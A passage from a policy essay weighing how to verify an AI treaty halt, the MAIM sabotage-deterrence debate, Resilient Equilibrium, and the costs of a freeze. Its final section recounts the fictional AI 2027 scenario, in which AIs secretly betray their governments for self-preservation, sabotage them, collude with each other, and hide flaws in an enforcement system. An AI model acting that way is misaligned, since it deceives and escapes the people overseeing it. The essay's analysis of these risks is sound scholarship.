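| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

The three layers that states could use now all depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work. Suppose each had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project. If the chances were independent, the three together would expose it 66% of the time, and all six layers 88% of the time. In the earlier example based on the RAND race model, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection passed 50%, even though the loser got nothing. But a state could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by frightening its engineers into silence. If those two layers count as one, the chance of exposure from the layers available now falls from 66% to 51%,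 just above that threshold.

The technical layers could eventually be much more exact. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the devices these solutions need did not yet exist, and nobody had tested the solutions against a determined government. One unsolved problem is how to scan a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design. MIRI's draft would initially avoid this problem by giving inspectors constant physical access to the chips.

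The two papers also differ in the size of the projects they target. Baker and colleagues want to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months, while MIRI's draft would forbid a private group of 17 chips. Seventeen chips would fit in a small room and use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, so neither satellites nor power companies would be likely to notice them. A treaty that limited only the largest projects would be much easier to check, but it would need the research ban even more, because better algorithms would let smaller projects achieve the same results.

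Research is hard to inspect because a new idea gives off no heat and uses no electricity that inspectors could detect. Scher and colleagues think the task is somewhat easier because few people can advance the field, by their estimate thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them and look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. This might catch a laboratory that used a forbidden discovery, but probably not one that saved it to use if the treaty collapsed.

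Inspection carries risks even for honest states. It could expose trade secrets, and a government that keeps a register of AI researchers might use it for other purposes. Baker and colleagues suggest equipment that analyses data without revealing it, and a rule that several parties must approve any penalty. Waiting is also risky, because Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably did not exist in 2025, but that some might appear as governments realised what was at stake.

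### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that great powers would wait for a treaty. They propose deterring bids for dominance by threatening sabotage, a plan they call MAIM. Under this plan, a state might first secretly spoil a rival's training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. The rest of their strategy is to keep advanced chips away from dangerous groups and to stay competitive in AI.

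Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, reply that the threat is not credible, partly because an attacker would have too many targets and too little reliable intelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it, so the threat might encourage such a state to hurry.

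Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage. Data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This argument is persuasive about delaying a project but less so about ending one, because a rival cut off from new chips would still have its existing ones.

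Rehman and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Suppose that winning is worth 10 more than stopping. If sabotage leaves a state no worse off than stopping would, racing is the better choice unless sabotage is certain. If the sabotaged state also loses 1 in wasted investment, the threat deters it only when sabotage has more than a 91% chance of success. A 50% chance is enough only if the sabotaged state loses an extra 10, so the attacker would have to add a punishment as large as the prize.

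Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced. The state would have to spend money on defence, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused to negotiate and hardened its data centres, others would know its intentions. These effects could make a race slower and safer, but that is much less than deterring it.

Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal does not yet meet the standard conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja offer the intelligence recursion as a red line, and say that a vague one can work too. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response,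 and no rival has tested where that threshold lies.

That comparison is weak because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a laboratory can automate its research in private. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, thinks such automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. Even with that much time, governments would have to act on uncertain intelligence, and Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If there were a 10% chance each year of a false alarm about an innocent project, there would be a 65% chance of at least one within a decade.

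Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race to build superintelligence. They think states will be tempted to sabotage each other whatever anyone proposes, and that MAIM would at least add warnings, gradual escalation and talks about red lines. They also hope MAIM would lead to verification by giving governments a strong reason to accept inspectors, which they rarely do otherwise. This is the best argument for MAIM, but it assumes that a public doctrine would restrain states already planning sabotage more than it would encourage others to start.

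MAIM is also unfair, because only states able to carry out the threat, including the United States and China, get a say. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Most other countries could do nothing, although an AI that escaped human control would endanger them just as much. The states that can strike would get a veto over superintelligence, much like the responder's right to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. They could trade this veto for a share of the gains, but MAIM does not specify what that share should be.

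### Living with a rival's progress

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is close to the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like attempts at domination. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, each would make its society and its data centres hard to disable, by dispersing, hiding and defending them. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and strike back, and he wants an equivalent for AI.

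Mazarr's plan relies on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no state ever faces a moment when it must attack or submit. If he is wrong, a state about to fall hopelessly behind would have the strongest reason to break its promise not to attack, just when that promise mattered most. He concedes that promises would not be enough by themselves, and that leaders' beliefs will matter at least as much as the facts.

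Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also take inspiration from the Cold War. They think the most dangerous belief is that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to build an AI industry that can withstand attacks and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win or slow the race to AGI.

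If either plan worked, coming second would be less of a disaster. In the race models, that makes restraint easier, even though neither plan requires it. But both Mazarr's plan and Frelinger and Mueller's would still let AI advance, so they offer limited protection if the main danger is that someone loses control of it. They also suit rich countries best. A poor country has no data centres to disperse and can't keep up by investing more, and neither plan guarantees it anything.

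States cannot easily combine these plans with MAIM or a halt, because each approach requires something different of data centres. MAIM works only if data centres remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening them could look like a drastic escalation. A halt requires states to declare their data centres and let inspectors in, whereas Resilient Equilibrium would have states hide some of theirs. A government that spread its chips among secret sites to survive an attack would look like one preparing to break a treaty, so rivals would have to agree on one approach before they started building.

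### What a freeze would cost each side

A halt has a great advantage over every plan that lets the race continue, because neither side would need to trust a promise. In the worked example of preventive war, the declining state needed a guarantee because its rival's chance of winning was about to jump. If a halt kept that chance at 0.5, war would remain worth 0.4 a period to the declining state, so its rival would have to leave it at least 40% to avoid a fight. However, both would have to wait for the wealth that superintelligence might bring.

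The two sides would still give up different things. If the best American model was a year ahead of the best Chinese one when the treaty began, it would stay ahead, because Chinese developers could no longer train anything large enough to match it. A fairer treaty would give China access to the best existing models, or retire the models that exceed the new limit.

Americans could complain too. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead", since the United States could no longer use its advantage to build superintelligence. A president who believes that the winner of a race takes everything would see this as an enormous concession, while one who thinks a race would probably end in catastrophe would see it as a very small one.

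Countries outside the council would have much less choice. They could join a treaty that they do not govern or do without advanced chips, because under MIRI's draft only members may own or operate AI chips that could help to build superintelligence without supervision. In return for joining, members would get access to computing power for permitted uses, and perhaps help with security. The draft models this offer on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its central rule is fairer than that treaty's, because the United States and China would have to give up superintelligence like everyone else.

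The agreement might become unfair when its restrictions end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have spent years solving safety problems, and perhaps once a cautious, globally monitored project exists to continue the work. If the United States and China alone decided when to lift the restrictions, they could also decide who owned the project. A country that had obeyed the rules for 20 years might then be as far behind as when it joined. The original treaty could prevent this by fixing each member's share of any later project before anyone knew what the project would be worth.

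Inspection could also bring latecomers an immediate benefit. Baker and colleagues note that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, partly because it can't tell how buyers will use them. If inspectors could check, the United States could drop the general ban and sell the chips for civilian purposes. But a country that accepted inspectors would be relying on the United States not to find another reason for refusing to sell.

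### An AI that enforces the treaty

All of these treaties rely on governments to punish cheating, but a government might become too weak to do so, or so strong that nobody could punish it. One idea is to have an AI enforce the treaty instead. In one ending of the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty, and the two governments then agree to create a new AI whose main purpose is to enforce it. Each side replaces its chips with tamper-evident ones that run only this AI. After that, neither side can break the treaty even if it wants to.

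If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem. The declining state could accept a promised share, because its rival could no longer withhold it. But each government would have to trust several things it could not easily check.

Each government would have to believe that the system's real goal was to enforce the treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody could adjust an AI's internal settings to give it a particular goal. In the scenario, researchers have learned to specify an AI's goals by the time the two sides sign. Without that ability, the governments would be handing power to a system whose real goals nobody knew.

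Each government would also have to trust the AI that helped design the system for it. In the scenario, the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government in return for its own survival and a share of distant space. China's leaders discover this only later, when their AI systems sabotage their attempt to suppress protests. In the scenario's other ending, both countries' AIs betray their governments and design a joint system that serves the AIs. Even without a betrayal, the country with the weaker AI would be at a disadvantage, because its AI might miss a flaw that the stronger AI had hidden in the system.

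The hardware would raise the same doubts as the verification devices, since someone has to make the chips and the other side has to check them. Both governments would also need to know that no powerful chips remained elsewhere. In the scenario, the replacement takes several months, during which either side could change its mind.

A halt on MIRI's terms could not use such an enforcer, because training it would break the treaty. A simpler program might be more useful, running on a sealed computer inside a data centre, reading the inspection data, and reporting only whether someone had exceeded a limit. Experts from both governments could examine it beforehand, and people would decide how to respond to its reports. The program would protect secrets and make cheating easier to detect, but it would not solve the problem of how to punish a state that had become too strong to fear the others.

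An AI that nobody could overrule would also make the original terms permanent. If the United States and China designed it alone, every other country would have to accept a division it had no part in making. India got better terms on nuclear trade by holding out, which no state could do under a self-enforcing treaty.
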